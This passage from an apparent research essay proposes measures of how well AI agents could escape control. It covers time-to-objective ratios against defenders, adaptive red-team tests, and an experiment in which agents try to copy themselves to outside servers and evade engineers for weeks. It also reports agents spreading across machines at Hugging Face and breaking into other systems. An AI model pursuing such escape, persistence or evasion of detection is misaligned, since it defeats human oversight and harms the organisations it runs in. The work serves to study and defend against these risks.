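Real models already rank differently depending on whether the game pauses. GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in most of the paused games but lost badly when the games kept running. The race model, again with invented numbers, can show how the same reversal might happen in an escape.

Suppose a careful agent takes six minutes per step and makes a fatal error on one step in 2,000, while a fast agent takes 36 seconds per step and makes a fatal error on one step in 200. The careful agent would rank far higher on task horizon, because it can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, but the fast agent would rank far higher on speed. Both attempt the 200-step escape, with the same chances of being noticed as before.

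| Response delay | Careful agent escapes | Fast agent escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24% | 29% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 37% |
| 12 hours | 52% | 37% |
| 20 hours | 90% | 37% |

The fast agent is more dangerous to a company that responds within about seven hours, and the careful agent is more dangerous to a slower one. A developer therefore couldn't tell which agent to worry about from their horizons and speeds alone.

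### Time to reach an objective, divided by defenders' time

Schwartau's rule for network defence suggests a measure that includes both sides:

$$r = \frac{\text{time the agent needs to reach its objective}}{\text{time people need to detect and stop it}}$$

If $r$ is below 1, the agent finishes first. The numerator includes waiting and time spent repairing mistakes, so it depends on more than how fast the agent responds. At Hugging Face, the agents spread from one machine in less than 13 hours and stayed active for about 46 hours, so $r$ was below 0.3 for that stage of the attack.

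A developer can't publish a single $r$ for a new model, because $r$ also depends on how quickly the defender responds. If Hugging Face had shut the agents out within ten hours, the same 13 hours would have given an $r$ of 1.3. The developer could instead publish how long the model takes to reach some standard objectives, and each company could measure its own detection and response time in unannounced drills. A company that needed five hours to detect and respond would then know which models could reach which objectives in less time.

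Averaging the time over successful runs would be misleading, because an agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts, in one hour, would look more dangerous than one that succeeds half the time in six hours. A better measure would be the share of all runs that reach the objective before people's time is up. This share falls both when an agent is slow and when it loses track of what it is doing.

The closest existing trend to this is the shrinking time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. But this trend covers only one stage of an attack and leaves out how quickly defenders respond.

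Companies could easily make their side of the ratio look better than it is. Staff who know a drill is coming will watch for it, and they won't dismiss the alert the way OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. Supporters of the coherence view could also object that an escape has no fixed end, because the agent must stay free afterwards. Researchers could partly answer this objection by choosing an objective such as keeping a copy running for 30 days while people search for it.

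### Success against people who adapt

A test against people comes closest to the danger, but a single win rate can obscure whether people are learning to beat the agent. OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate, for example, obscures the one team that found a repeatable way to beat it. A better measure would compare an agent's success in its first encounter with a team to its success in the tenth. If its success fell from 40% to 5%, people would be learning to stop it, but if it fell only to 35%, experience would be helping them little, and a company could not count on improving after its first incident.

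Such results are hard to compare between models. A team that has learned from one agent has an advantage against the next, so every model would need new teams, which might be better or worse than the previous ones. The samples would also be small. If an agent beat eight of 20 teams, its true success rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%, a range too wide to show a change between one model and its successor.

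Time is a further obstacle. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a task horizon, even though no people take part in the runs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a programme that gave several teams ten encounters each might not finish with one model before the next came out. Defenders would have to reserve this testing for the most worrying models and identify those with a quicker method.

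### Reliability over long undertakings

Supporters of the coherence view might reasonably prefer a stricter measure than the 50% horizon, since an agent that fails half the time is not what they have in mind. The strictest measure METR publishes is the 80% horizon. It explains that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few faulty tasks could distort it. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, METR's curve would put the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than five minutes.

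Reliability in ordinary work also seems to be well below what the benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares METR's results with figures from inside AI companies. He puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours on METR's tasks. In real research work, he finds 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments, and nine minutes at Google, respectively 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on the benchmark trend.

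Some of that gap comes from the unit of measurement, since experts on their own projects may work up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat benchmark hours as hours of real work, but research is often less clearly defined than hacking, and agents may be more reliable at hacking.

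OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

If the risk of failure were constant over time, a 46% success rate would fall to about 21% on tasks twice as long, well below OpenAI's 35%. The agents may have become more reliable as they went on, but differences in difficulty between tasks would produce the same pattern, as Zhao's argument about METR's data implies. We therefore can't tell how long an agent stays reliable from its average success at each task length.

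An agent's measured planning horizon also doesn't show whether it avoided mistakes or recovered from them. Researchers could easily test recovery by disrupting some runs, for example by revoking a password or deleting a file halfway through. If an agent completed 60% of ordinary tasks but only 20% of the disrupted ones, it would be fragile in a way that its horizon doesn't reveal. Researchers would have to vary the disruptions so that developers couldn't train a model to expect particular ones. The test would imitate an opponent's first move but wouldn't replace an opponent who thinks. A program could run it on every new model.

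### What developers and evaluators track

Companies and researchers that monitor for loss of control mostly track things other than speed or planning horizon. Chin and colleagues summarise several approaches. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (2026) list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and drift in the model or its behaviour. Meta's framework gives examples of abilities that could make loss of control possible, including autonomous AI research and recognising when someone is testing or monitoring the model. Google DeepMind considers whether models could undermine human control. xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy, and the South Korean company NAVER reassesses its models after major improvements in performance.

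Neither speed nor task horizon appears in this short summary, though the frameworks may cover them elsewhere. Most of these items concern whether a model would try to escape control or hide the attempt, while speed and horizon concern whether it would succeed. Both questions matter, since OpenAI's agents almost stopped breaking into other systems once they had different instructions and software.

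Some evaluations do use long tasks to test how well AI can do AI research. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks in September. To judge whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, METR relied mainly on how it handled long, difficult tasks. METR didn't assess whether the model would misbehave. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Such signs could warn that other abilities are about to improve, but they don't measure how well an agent would do against a company's engineers.

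OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies share a measure called *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text before its later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi welcomes the proposal but objects that the measure leaves out that later training. He notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same. Figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) imply that the task horizon grew about 90-fold between those two models, from four minutes to about six hours, an increase that perplexity alone would not have shown.

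METR considers the choice of indicator unsettled. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists, among other aims, finding better predictors of the abilities that could lead to loss of control and learning more about how benchmark scores relate to what models can do in practice.

### A test that would separate the two views

Researchers could compare the two views directly by giving one agent the same objective against the same engineers and changing only its speed and its memory. They would need a closed copy of a company's network and four versions of the agent:

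1. the normal agent;
2. an agent that takes ten times as long over each decision cycle;
3. an agent that loses its memory every 100 actions;
4. an agent with both handicaps.

The slow agent should think as much as the normal one before each action, or the researchers couldn't separate the effect of speed from that of judgement. They should also add the delay before the agent looks at the network, not after it has chosen an action, so that it isn't also handicapped by old information.

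The researchers should measure the agent's memory span in actions because an agent that forgot everything each hour would complete far fewer actions between memory losses when slowed down. After each loss, the agent would get back its original instructions but none of its notes. The researchers would also have to look for notes outside the agent's own files, since some of the agents in July picked up material that earlier ones had left behind. They could allow such notes in some extra runs to find out how well the notes replace memory.

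Each version would attempt a short objective and a long one. The short one might be to get a copy of itself onto an outside server by morning, and the long one to keep that copy running for two weeks while the engineers search for it. The views' predictions differ most on the long objective. If the fast agent without memory usually keeps its copy running for the two weeks, a series of short plans is enough, and the case for coherence is much weaker. If the slow agent with its memory succeeds about as often as the normal one, speed adds little. The race model predicts that each handicap would greatly reduce the chance of success over so many steps.

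A good result for the agent without memory would still be open to dispute, because the agent might stay on course by rereading its instructions and checking which machines it controls. The test would then show that an agent can be coherent without remembering much, and supporters of the coherence view could fairly reply that their view never required more memory than that.

The engineers would learn from each run, so a team that faced the normal agent first would have an advantage against the slow one. Different teams should therefore face the four versions in different orders, without knowing which version they are facing. The researchers could record when each team noticed the agent and when it stopped the agent, and use these times to calculate the denominator of the ratio $r$ for that team.

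In the race model, the fast agent had a success rate of 37% and the original agent 12%. To detect a difference that large, the researchers would need about 45 runs of each of the four versions, or 180 in all, and probably more because repeated runs with the same team aren't independent. One team would need 180 nights for the short objective and almost seven years for the two-week objective. Ten teams would need about eight months for the two-week objective, and several new models would come out before they finished.
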